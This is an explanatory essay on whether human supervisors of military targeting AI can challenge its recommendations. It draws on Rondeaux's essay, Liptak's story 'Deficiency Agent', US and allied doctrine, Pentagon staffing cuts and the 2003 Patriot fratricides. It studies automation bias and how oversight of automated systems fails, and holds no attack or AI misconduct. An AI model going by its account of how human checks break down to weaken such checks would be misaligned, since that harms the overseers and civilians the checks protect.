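# How human supervisors of military AI lose standing when they challenge its recommendations

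## What a human supervisor of military AI does, and the claim that the role is being devalued

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to recommend targets and routes and to suggest what an object on a screen probably is. Human supervisors are the people assigned to check those recommendations before or while a unit acts on them. They can be of any rank, and may be intelligence analysts, lawyers, junior officers or technicians riding with a convoy. In *The Algorithmic Fog of War* (30 January 2026), Candace Rondeaux, who directs research programmes at the think tank New America, argued that militaries are devaluing the role. She writes that supervisors hold positions "without authority to challenge algorithmic determinations", and that junior officers learn that questioning an AI output marks them as obstacles. She is concerned as much with standing, meaning how far a unit hears and respects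 a person's judgement, as with formal authority. A supervisor can have authority on paper but lack standing.

Rondeaux starts from the opacity of military AI systems, which present confident recommendations without showing how they reached them. A person who doubts a recommendation therefore has little to examine, and may be unable to tell a malfunction from enemy interference. Competition also discourages caution, since a military that hesitates risks falling behind one that does not. Buyers focus more on what a system can detect or predict than on how it changes who is accountable. After a failure, responsibility is hard to assign because the supervisor lacked power, the officer followed protocol and the software did what its designers built it to do. Rondeaux does not expect better engineering to fix this. She proposes supervisor posts with more authority, attention to enemy deception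 and training in when to override, but grants that supervisors with more authority slow decisions down where speed is an advantage.

Little of this rests on documented cases. The essay opens with an artillery commander in eastern Ukraine whose two targeting programs, Delta and Kropyva, disagree about which target matters most. He questions them, and the institutional answer is to trust the algorithm and strike. Rondeaux introduces him with the word "picture" and gives neither a name nor a source, so he is best read as an illustration. The programs are real, as is Ukraine's 92nd Assault Brigade, which fell back on text messages when its Starlink satellite link faltered before Russia's offensive of May 2024, but those details concern opacity and jamming. Rondeaux cites no survey, personnel record or named officer to show how armies treat people who object.

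### The convoy in "Deficiency Agent"

Much of her argument draws on a short story, Andrew Liptak's *Deficiency Agent*, which the same magazine published alongside the essay. In the story, US Marines in an unnamed country take their routes from TION, an AI system that combines satellite images, intercepted messages and camera footage. Parker, a systems support officer, travels with the platoon to catch strange outputs, because someone decided that adding a person was cheaper than rebuilding the software. The Marines call the post a "deficiency" when they think Parker can't hear them.

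Before a supply run, TION chooses a long detour without giving a reason. Parker tells Lieutenant Jacobs that the route looks wrong and guesses that it is meant to collect fresh camera footage. Jacobs, who has just come from a school that largely teaches officers to leave such systems alone, replies that TION may have its reasons and that it's "not my call". Later, in a village, TION proposes a diversion around a traffic jam, and Jacobs accepts it while Parker is still checking what seems odd about the jam. Parker sends up a small drone, which finds an empty street and a child pulling a wagon full of old phones whose signals imitate a crowd. The first rocket arrives before Jacobs can finish ordering a halt, and a Marine is badly wounded. Hours later, Parker and Jacobs discover that the original detour was meant to free a jammed wiper on the dusty lens of a sensor tower.

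Rondeaux's summary merges these events. Jacobs overrules an objection to the detour that brings the convoy into the village, but nobody has yet warned him of an ambush, and the platoon reaches the gunmen because of the diversion around the false traffic jam. Her essay also omits much that complicates the lesson. TION locates the attackers and plots the escape. When it then directs the convoy onward with a dying man aboard, Jacobs stops the truck and refuses to move until the base sends an aircraft, which it does within minutes. As the lieutenant, Jacobs could defy the system all along, while the person whose job was to doubt it had to persuade him.

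The plot came from a holiday drive, not a military incident. Liptak explained in *Read my new short story, "Deficiency Agent"* that Google Maps kept steering the car back towards a traffic jam. The publishers then chose Rondeaux to write a companion piece, so neither text can serve as evidence for the other.

### From a recommendation to a strike

TION, Delta and Kropyva are all decision-support systems, which recommend targets, routes or identifications for a person to accept or reject. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, contrasts these systems with autonomous weapons, which, once activated, identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a fighter will attack unless something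 prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that efforts to reduce the risk must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the software's output.

One system can belong to both categories. Crews of the American Patriot air-defence system can run it in manual mode, where an operator decides whether to engage, or in automatic mode, where the system engages by itself. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

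Military doctrines divide targeting in different ways, but Blanchard and Bruun condense several of them into four phases. Commanders set the goals. Staff identify targets, put them on lists and choose the means of attack. A unit then finds the target and strikes it, and afterwards staff assess the result. Militaries reportedly already use decision-support systems to nominate and rank targets, and such systems can also help to track people, pick weapons and estimate damage. At least on paper, several people check a recommendation before a strike. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* describes analysts who verify the intelligence, legal teams who review it and commanders who make the final decision. Any of these people may be the human supervisor. However, a system that ranks targets also influences which ones people notice, and a supervisor cannot easily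 question what it leaves out.

The US military already uses the Maven Smart System, a digital map and mission-control platform made by Palantir, in every one of its combatant commands, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). When the United States attacked Iran in 2026, it struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) described AI tools as critical to the campaign. Amoussou's *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (2026), citing a Bloomberg report on internal documents, says that in April the Pentagon approved a targeting doctrine that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets. The Air Force reissued its targeting publication on 1 May to follow the joint doctrine, and according to the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly*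 (2026) it added requirements on limiting civilian harm.

### In the loop and on the loop

Officials usually describe the supervisor's place in terms of a "loop", meaning the cycle of decision and action. A system with a human in the loop uses force only on a person's command, while a system with a human on the loop acts by itself as a person watches and can override it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches these phrases to the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" weapons. A weapon's category depends on operating procedure as well as engineering. Anduril marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call on each engagement, which puts that person in the loop.

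DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, thinks in *The End of the Loop* that the Pentagon should drop terms like "in the loop" and "on the loop". He points out that which term applies depends on the process one has in mind. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, and on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead. More seriously, "in the loop" sets no minimum for what the person does. An analyst who studies the evidence for an hour and one who clicks "approve" every few seconds are both in the loop.

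DiNapoli also finds a gap in the regulation of AI that helps develop targets, as opposed to AI inside weapons. The main US policy, Directive 3000.09, concerns autonomy in weapon systems. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes. The directive's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the British standard, quoted by the Australian Army's site The Cove, is "appropriate human oversight". Neither phrase specifies whether a sergeant who doubts a target may halt the strike.

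A commander can make every lethal decision and still ignore the analyst who objects, so public assurances that humans decide do not show that commanders heed objections. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," according to CNN. The International Committee of the Red Cross also stresses that the humans who use a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law of war. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 doubted that human approval is enough to secure control. They worried that AI shortens the time in which anyone can intervene.

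### Failing to see an error and failing to be heard

Several researchers trace the weakness in human supervision to the supervisor's own attention. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, which can lead people to follow its suggestions despite contradictory information. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), which is about safety regulation, describes reviewers who also fail to act when the system doesn't prompt them. In targeting, that would be an analyst who does not look for civilians because the software flagged none. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026), writing at the US National Defense University, say that a fast and consistent system makes its users less questioning. They call this effect measurable, though they report no measurements, and expect the problem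 to grow as people move from making decisions to supervising them.

People can also err by rejecting a machine's advice when it is right, which is called algorithm aversion. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whom the US Navy tells to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because manual correction makes a crash more likely. Kahn argues more broadly that putting a human in front of a machine can create a false sense of security. A rise in objections therefore does not in itself improve oversight.

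Rondeaux's claim concerns supervisors who, unlike biased ones, see the error but lack the standing to challenge it, so they either speak and are ignored or keep quiet. The difference is easy to miss from outside because both problems leave an approved recommendation in the log. A unit whose supervisors never object may have an excellent system, inattentive supervisors or frightened ones, and an inspector cannot tell which from the approval rate alone. The remedies also differ, since training people to spot errors does not help someone who already spots them and has learned not to mention them. The two problems may also reinforce each other, because a supervisor whose doubts never change anything has less reason to look for errors, though that is an inference and not a finding.

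A challenge is a supervisor's stated doubt about a recommendation, whether or not it changes anything. For challenges to protect anyone, four things have to happen:

1. The supervisor notices the error.
2. The supervisor voices the doubt.
3. Someone with the power to act on the doubt does so, in time.
4. The supervisor can do the same again without harm to their career.

Parker's objection to the detour got through the first two steps and stopped at Jacobs. Parker was also only half right, sensing that the route did not serve the convoy but guessing the wrong reason. With the phones, Parker saw the deception, said so and convinced the lieutenant at once, but seconds too late. Although Jacobs treats Parker with more respect after the ambush, Liptak's story ends before the fourth step, so readers never learn what Jacobs would write about Parker in his next report.

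### Three claims that evidence could settle

Rondeaux makes three claims: supervisors lack the authority to call a stop, those who challenge a recommendation suffer for it, and others learn to keep quiet by watching them. Each could be true while the others are false.

Stop authority is the formal power to halt action on a recommendation without first getting a superior's agreement. It is the easiest of the three to check, because orders, post descriptions and operating procedures either grant it or do not. Parker was free to challenge TION but had no power to stop the trucks. However, a document that grants the power shows only that it exists formally. Records of supervisors halting an action would show that the power works, as would exercises with a seeded error, a wrong recommendation that the organisers plant to see whether anyone catches and stops it.

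To show that supervisors who challenge AI recommendations are penalized for it, an investigator would need to compare their evaluations, postings and promotions with those of similar colleagues who did not object. That requires units to record challenges. The comparison would also have to separate sound objections from poor ones, since a supervisor who keeps rejecting good recommendations may deserve a low rating. Individual complaints of reprisal can prove that punishment happens, but not how often. Some penalties are also missing from promotion records, such as a nickname like "deficiency" that lowers a supervisor's standing.

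The claim about silence is the hardest to test, because the evidence for it is something people did not say. A fall in the number of challenges could mean that supervisors are afraid or that the software has improved. Researchers could use anonymous surveys to ask supervisors whether they have kept a doubt to themselves, and why. They could also run an exercise in which supervisors privately write down their judgement of each recommendation before they speak, then compare the two. The command climate matters here, meaning what members of a unit believe their commander rewards, tolerates and punishes. That belief can be mistaken, so people may keep quiet even in a unit that has never punished anyone. They may also have learned to defer before they arrived, as Jacobs did at officer school, so researchers who find silence should ask respondents where they learned it.

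## Deciding what rank and power the supervisor holds

An armed force that assigns someone to check an AI system must decide what that person may do when a recommendation looks wrong. A supervisor with the least power can only advise, and the commander may still go ahead. One with more power can delay the action for a fixed time or require the commander to get a second opinion, and one with stop authority can halt the action. The force must also choose the supervisor's rank and profession, and who writes the supervisor's performance reports. Published rules settle very little of this, so whoever drafts a unit's procedures decides most of it.

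### From advice to a veto

Advice takes the least time and leaves no doubt that the commander is responsible for the decision. It can also change how a unit fights if the commander wants it. The investigative newsroom ProPublica reviewed notes by Wes Bryant, a former special operations targeting specialist who later worked on reducing civilian harm at the Pentagon. The notes describe a three-person team of civilian-harm advisers in Joint Special Operations Command. Admiral Frank Bradley, who then led the command, ordered reviews of errant strikes and used the findings to mandate changes. But Bryant says every command's first response to a report of civilian deaths is to deny it, and a commander who reacts that way can ignore an adviser.

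An article on The Cove drafts several procedures for Australian units to try, and one of them gives advice slightly more weight. A named officer flags a recommended target when the data behind it are suspect, for instance because a coalition partner supplied them or someone recently updated the model. The strike can still go ahead, so the flag doesn't protect anyone at the target that day, but it changes the paperwork and triggers a review afterwards. Flagging takes almost no time and creates a record of the challenge.

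The Cove's "second pair of eyes" rule goes further by requiring a second officer to also authorise any AI-recommended strike above a set threshold, such as a given probability of civilian harm. The unit's procedure would fix the threshold, the second officer's rank and role, and the longest delay the check may cause. Capping the delay addresses the obvious complaint from commanders, but the procedure also has to specify what happens when the time runs out. A second officer who doesn't answer the radio has in effect approved the strike if it then goes ahead, or stopped it if it lapses. In The Cove's own scenario, a commander has ninety seconds to authorise a strike, so a second opinion that takes two minutes would amount to a refusal.

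A second opinion also has to draw on different information. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. A second officer reading the same reports would probably have agreed with him. Ramos thinks that software that could flag contradictions between sensors might have changed the outcome, though he opposes letting a machine decide.

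Stop authority suits cases in which the supervisor has no time to persuade anyone. It also makes sense because a unit can often carry out a wrongly postponed strike later but can never undo one. This reasoning is weaker in defence, where a supervisor who wrongly halts the interception of an incoming missile may get the whole crew killed. Even in an attack, a target who escapes because of a needless halt may kill people later. A force could therefore grant stop authority over planned strikes on buildings, for example, and withhold it for air defence.

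Armies already accept in training that the power to stop an activity need not depend on rank. On a US Army firing range, for example, anyone who sees something unsafe can call a cease-fire. A halt there delays training by only a few minutes, and the range staff know who may restart the shooting. A targeting cell would also need to know who can lift a stop and on what evidence. If the commander can lift it at once without giving a reason, the supervisor can only cause a short delay and have the objection logged.

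### Who holds the post and who rates them

A junior operator watches the screen and sees an odd output first. There are also enough operators to cover every shift. However, they have the least standing, and the officer they would have to contradict often writes their performance reviews. An experienced specialist can better tell a malfunction from an unusual but correct output, as Parker tried to do in Liptak's story, but may know too little about the tactical situation to judge how much harm a halt would do.

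Lawyers have professional independence that operators lack. In the United States, federal law forbids Pentagon officials from interfering with the independent legal advice that judge advocates, the military's uniformed lawyers, give to commanders. But the commander still makes the decision. A lawyer who relies on the facts on the screen can also approve a strike that would be lawful if those facts were true. To address this, The Cove proposes a script of five questions for the legal officer, including whether the target is lawful on evidence the unit holds independently of the AI, and what the lawyer would want to know with ten more seconds. The legal officer has only thirty seconds in the ninety-second scenario, so a unit would have to rehearse the script for it to be useful.

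The commander can already stop a strike and has nobody to persuade. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that human responsibility should sit at this level. They say that "meaningful human control", a phrase common in debates about autonomous weapons, assumes that people will manage machines in detail, which becomes impractical as machines do more by themselves. They prefer to build on mission command, in which leaders set the purpose and the acceptable risk, then trust subordinates to use their initiative. But commanders answer for results, and as supervisors they would be checking decisions they already want to make. They also can't look closely at every target on a long list.

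Mission command can also support a junior supervisor's authority to stop an action, although Hepworth and colleagues do not make that argument. If a commander has ordered that nobody strike a building without a recent look at it, a sergeant who halts a strike because nobody has looked recently is carrying out the commander's intent. The best arrangement may be to let the person at the screen halt an action on a few grounds agreed in advance. Only someone more senior could restart it, and they would have to record a reason. This keeps most of the speed without requiring a sergeant to win an argument with a colonel. No published trial has compared this arrangement with the alternatives, so a unit would have to test it.

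Who the supervisor reports to matters as much as rank. A supervisor who reports within the unit knows the mission and can act quickly, but depends on the commander for evaluations and future postings. One who reports elsewhere can object at less risk, but commanders may share less with an outsider, and contacting another headquarters takes time. A force can also place a supervisor in the unit and have an outside office write the performance reports. The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme had a partly similar structure, with teams embedded in regional commands and a coordinating centre of about 30 people near Washington.

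### What the rules require

None of the main public texts on military AI gives a subordinate the power to halt action on an AI recommendation. Most require human judgement without specifying whose prevails when two people disagree.

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026) and reissued it in January 2023. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, found that the new version clarified the policy without changing much of substance. The directive requires designers to let "commanders and operators" exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, and to give trained operators clear procedures for switching a system's functions on and off. Because it covers operators as well as commanders, it gives junior supervisors some help,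 but an operator who knows how to switch off a weapon may still be under orders to leave it running.

The directive also leaves out software that only recommends targets, the gap DiNapoli identified. CSIS argues for treating the software that connects sensors, targets and weapons as a weapon system in its own right. This would extend the directive's scrutiny to much of the decision-support software that supervisors check, but it would not by itself give supervisors a veto.

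The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered an update to the directive and also requires a review every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline for the update in early September, so a unit that relies on the 2023 wording should check whether it has been replaced. The stated aim of the update is to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum also bars commercial companies from being able to disable a system that the armed forces depend on. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, but it does not specify who should have that ability or who inside the armed forces may halt action on a system's output. It also provides for a classified annex, so the public text may not be the whole policy.

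The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum makes the chain of command, not external regulators, accountable for AI. In practice, this favours choosing supervisors from inside the unit, who answer to the people they may need to contradict.

Congress may also require humans to keep authority over lethal force. Senator Mark Kelly put a provision to ensure this into the annual defence bill in June 2026, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Such a guarantee would stop a machine from making the final decision, but it would not necessarily help an analyst who disagrees with the human who makes it.

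International texts are no more specific. In 2023 the United States launched the legally non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than fifty states have endorsed. The declaration calls for senior officials to oversee high-consequence uses, for training that reduces automation bias and for the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. It does not assign that ability to a particular rank. Hepworth and colleagues note that the United Nations group of government experts on autonomous weapons has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The longer phrase gives governments more room to decide how much control a situation needs, and it too concerns weapons, not software that advises people.

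Britain's 2024 defence AI rules call for "appropriate human oversight", alongside an earlier commitment to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". Australia's March 2026 policy requires lawfulness, adherence to values-based principles and proportionate controls. An article in The Cove complains that these policies do not specify what standard a commander must apply to a strike that an AI system recommends, especially if a coalition partner built the system to its own rules. The article ends by reminding Australian soldiers, "You can say no." This appeals to their courage, but a soldier who refuses has no published procedure to cite.

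The law of war comes closest to requiring a supervisor to stop an attack. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. The protocol binds Britain and Australia, but the United States has never ratified it. Soldiers must also refuse orders that are clearly unlawful. A supervisor's doubt usually meets neither test. An analyst who suspects that a building's label is out of date doesn't know that the strike would be unlawful, and needs time to find out.

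The European Union's AI Act is much more explicit, but it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to its preamble, international law is the more appropriate framework for these, and national security remains the responsibility of member states. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them. Under Article 14, designers must make it possible for overseers to disregard or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. If a system identifies a person remotely by their face or other biometric data, two qualified people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. A European employer that screens job applicants with AI will therefore have to give its overseer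 authority, but no equivalent European rule protects an analyst who checks targets. A defence ministry could still copy the Act's wording into its own orders.

### How the Pentagon treated its checking posts in 2025 and 2026

While these texts called for human judgement, the US Defense Department was removing many of the people whose job was to question strikes, weapons and legal advice. Its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme, which the Biden administration formalised in 2022, had about 200 people assigned to it. NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) describes how they helped commanders confirm that targets were military, drew up lists of places that forces must not strike, and suggested smaller or more precise weapons. A wrong AI recommendation would have to get past these checks, though none of this was specific to AI.

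Former staff told ProPublica that about 90% of the programme had been cut, and NPR also reported a 90% cut. At Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, a team of ten shrank to one. The command later refilled what ProPublica calls "a handful" of the posts for the 2026 campaign against Iran, and a US official told NPR that commands were paying for such analysts out of their own budgets. Former staff believe the full programme could have made a difference in that campaign, which began with the strike on a girls' school in Minab. Their opinion is informed, but they had reason to value their own work.

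By law, the Pentagon cannot formally close the programme's coordinating centre without the approval of Congress, but according to Bryant the centre now has "no mission or mandate or budget". A force that wants independent supervisors should therefore protect their funding and their access to operations as well as the office itself.

The law also protected the senior lawyers from interference with their advice, but it did not keep them in their posts. In February 2025, a month after taking office, Hegseth dismissed the top judge advocates general. He told Fox News that he wanted lawyers who give sound constitutional advice and "don't exist to attempt to be roadblocks to anything". In May 2025 he also cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions, from about 94 staff to 46. He described the functions he was removing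 as redundant and not required by statute. Cuts like this can hurt supervisors who keep their jobs, because independent tests are one of the few ways to learn where a system tends to fail.

The department's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 applies similar reasoning to software. Hegseth wrote in it that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and set up a board that can waive requirements that do not come from statute. The strategy also requires AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, this implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. The strategy mainly covers buying and fielding AI, and does not tell commanders to ignore their analysts. But a stop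 authority that rested only on department policy would be the kind of requirement the board can waive.

The case for these changes is that the layers slowed commanders down without making civilians safer. Critics of the civilian-harm programme told ProPublica that the law of war and existing targeting procedures already protect civilians, and that more oversight could have a "chilling effect" on commanders who need to adapt quickly. NPR quotes Hegseth attacking "stupid rules of engagement" that he says interfere with winning. NSPM-11 blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that held back AI adoption. This argument has some merit, because each additional reviewer takes time, and if five people look at the same screen, each may assume that another has checked it.

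None of these statements includes a figure for how long the advisers delayed a strike, or an example of a target lost because of them. ProPublica reports that General Dan Caine, who now chairs the Joint Chiefs, wrote while seeking confirmation that commanders saw benefits from the programme. The refilled posts at Central Command suggest that planners wanted at least some of the advisers' work back once a large campaign began. The claim that the programme added no protection is weak on the published evidence, and how much it slowed operations is unknown.

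The cuts do not show that the department punished anyone for challenging an AI output. Removing a post means nobody is there to notice an error, whereas punishing a supervisor teaches others to keep quiet about errors they notice. Hegseth explained the lawyers' dismissal by the role he wanted lawyers to play, not by a dispute over an AI recommendation. Bryant's case is closer to reprisal. The Pentagon placed him on leave in March 2025, with his security clearance at risk, after he criticised the cuts in *The Washington Post* and *The Boston Globe*. But he had publicly objected to a policy, and no AI system was involved. Nor was one involved in the later dismissal of the Defense Intelligence Agency's director, whose agency had produced an unwelcome assessment of a strike.

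Staff who remain may not draw this distinction. A legal officer who has watched the most senior military lawyers lose their jobs as "roadblocks" could reasonably conclude that holding up a strike would endanger their own career, whether the target came from a person or a program. Rondeaux's claim about silence would then hold even if no one had faced reprisal for challenging an AI output. This is still an inference, and researchers would need to ask the officers to test it.

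## Training supervisors to disagree with the system

Supervisors can learn to defer long before they join a unit, as Lieutenant Jacobs did in Liptak's story. The US Army once taught the crews of its Patriot air-defence missiles to defer in a similar way. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units engaged 11 targets. Nine were ballistic missiles, and the crews hit all of them. The other two were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and three aircrew died. Patriot dates from the early 1980s and isn't AI in the current sense, but its crews had much the same job as today's supervisors, since they had to decide whether to believe the software's identification of what was on the radar.

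John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied both incidents for the general who commanded Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defence. His *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) quotes from the Army board of inquiry's classified reports, which outsiders cannot check. Britain published a summary of its own inquiry, and US Central Command released brief findings on each case.

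### The Tornado

Two soldiers ran each Patriot battery's air battle, sitting side by side at radar screens in a cabin on a truck. They reported to a battalion command post. On the night of 22 March, a Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), it had just begun to descend when Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The software classified objects partly by their flight profile and partly by whether they answered an electronic identification signal. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and were broad enough to fit a descending jet.

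The crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the identification signal and got no answer, probably because the Tornado's transponder had lost power without setting off a warning in the cockpit. The battery also hadn't loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used, which the inquiry thought made the accident more likely. The crew could see little of the surrounding air traffic. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed.

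The Patriot crew could have waited before firing, and the British inquiry concluded that the software would then probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews learned "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and this crew had practised recognising generic threats, not false alarms. It is unclear how long they had, since the Ministry of Defence puts it at about one minute and Hawley at less than ten seconds. In a minute they might have queried the neighbouring battery, but in ten seconds they could have done little except decide whether to trust the screen. Central Command found that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), and nobody faced discipline.

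### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before the system fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how they left batteries in automatic mode, in which Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, but kept the launchers on standby, so nothing could be fired until someone returned a launcher to "ready". The second shootdown happened with this precaution in place.

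On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk when a Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile. The command post also marked it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front detected a missile too and concluded it was heading for them. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that these matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident". But both batteries used Patriot, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

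*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a CBS 11 investigation that relies partly on unnamed Army sources, reports that the second battery's screen showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery's own position, and that the symbol did not resemble the false tracks the soldiers had seen before. They could have pressed a tab to check whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft.

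They didn't get the chance, because the tactical director at the command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first launcher to become ready fired, and White died. Because of the precaution, the order to get ready was enough to fire a missile, without anyone having to decide that the target was real.

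Central Command said the operators mistook the jet for a missile, but Hawley says that radar interference created a false missile track and that the interceptor, searching for a missile with its own seeker, found White's jet. According to Riggs, the battalion's data recorders were not working, which makes the events hard to reconstruct. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that Central Command also found that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, but a Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted. An Army board nevertheless recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair and attributed it to hindsight.

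### Soldiers who doubted the screen

Some Patriot soldiers had doubts before either aircraft was lost. Riggs was embedded with the battalion that later shot down White, and in the weeks before the invasion he saw its radar show missiles that did not exist. Once, an employee of Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon, threw open the command post door and yelled at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told the CBS crew that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. One officer wrote daily reports about the false tracks, which he said went to higher command, and the battalion commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon's representative, but Riggs saw no change in the rules of engagement. A battery in Jordan had the same problem, but according to an internal Army report, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Raytheon's training equipment could not reproduce the false tracks,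 so crews could not practise on them.

On the night White died, the system at a battery about 100 miles further south reclassified the other F/A-18 in his flight from an unknown object to an enemy missile. The battery had orders to launch, but its officers held fire to look at the flight data, and the jet got home. The next day, the battery that had shot down White saw fifteen missiles on its screen at once. It had lost contact with the command post and had authority to fire, but its commanders no longer trusted the system and did nothing.

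These are the closest things to an override in the public record of the Patriot shootdowns, though both accounts come from Riggs's unnamed sources. The southern battery was further from the supposed threat and had more time, so its restraint does not show that its officers were better trained. Riggs doesn't report how their superiors treated them afterwards. The Patriot case is therefore good evidence that an army can teach deference, but it isn't evidence about whether people who resist suffer for it.

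### What the Army had taught its crews

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the Fort Bliss commander, asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain how Patriot operators had come to have "absolute trust in automation". The team traced the problem to decisions that engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Designers had automated every function they could, which left operators with a job Vane described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The operators had to monitor the system and override it when it was wrong, which people do badly.

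Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this information never reached operator training or procedures. Developers assumed, without testing, that operators would compensate. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 made the Army even more confident in the system. Hawley writes that the organisation's culture emphasised "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." He gives no source for the quoted phrase, but explains that several such phrases come from the classified inquiry reports. The British summary uses almost the same words but omits "without question". Neither document cites a manual or lesson that contains the phrase, so it is best read as a description of the culture rather than an instruction to crews.

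The board of inquiry criticised Patriot's developers and users for a "fascination with and blind faith in technology", and its training for emphasising "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment". Crews learned to fight an air battle much as they learned to set up the equipment, by repeating a fixed sequence of steps. Units then assessed them on the same steps, so crews and commanders mistook good performance in drills for readiness. Hawley explains in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) that the crews involved in the shootdowns did what their training and command climate had reinforced. A soldier who paused to question the screen would have been departing from the drill, so training like this can keep crews silent even when nobody threatens their careers.

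Hawley had a stake in this diagnosis because he had made it before. In 1992 he wrote an unpublished paper on the dangers of automation in air defence and urged the people developing Patriot and its training to be cautious with automatic mode. He says his warnings had no effect. After the war, he noticed a copy of the paper on the desk of one of the inquiry's lead technical specialists, who told him that it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. This account is Hawley's own, but the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, separately recommended giving operators more control and training them on confusing scenarios that included surprises.

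### Weapon Safe and the stalled training reform

As a first fix after White's death, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot units in the field, barred crews from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get authorisation, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, and the rule was still in force in 2017.

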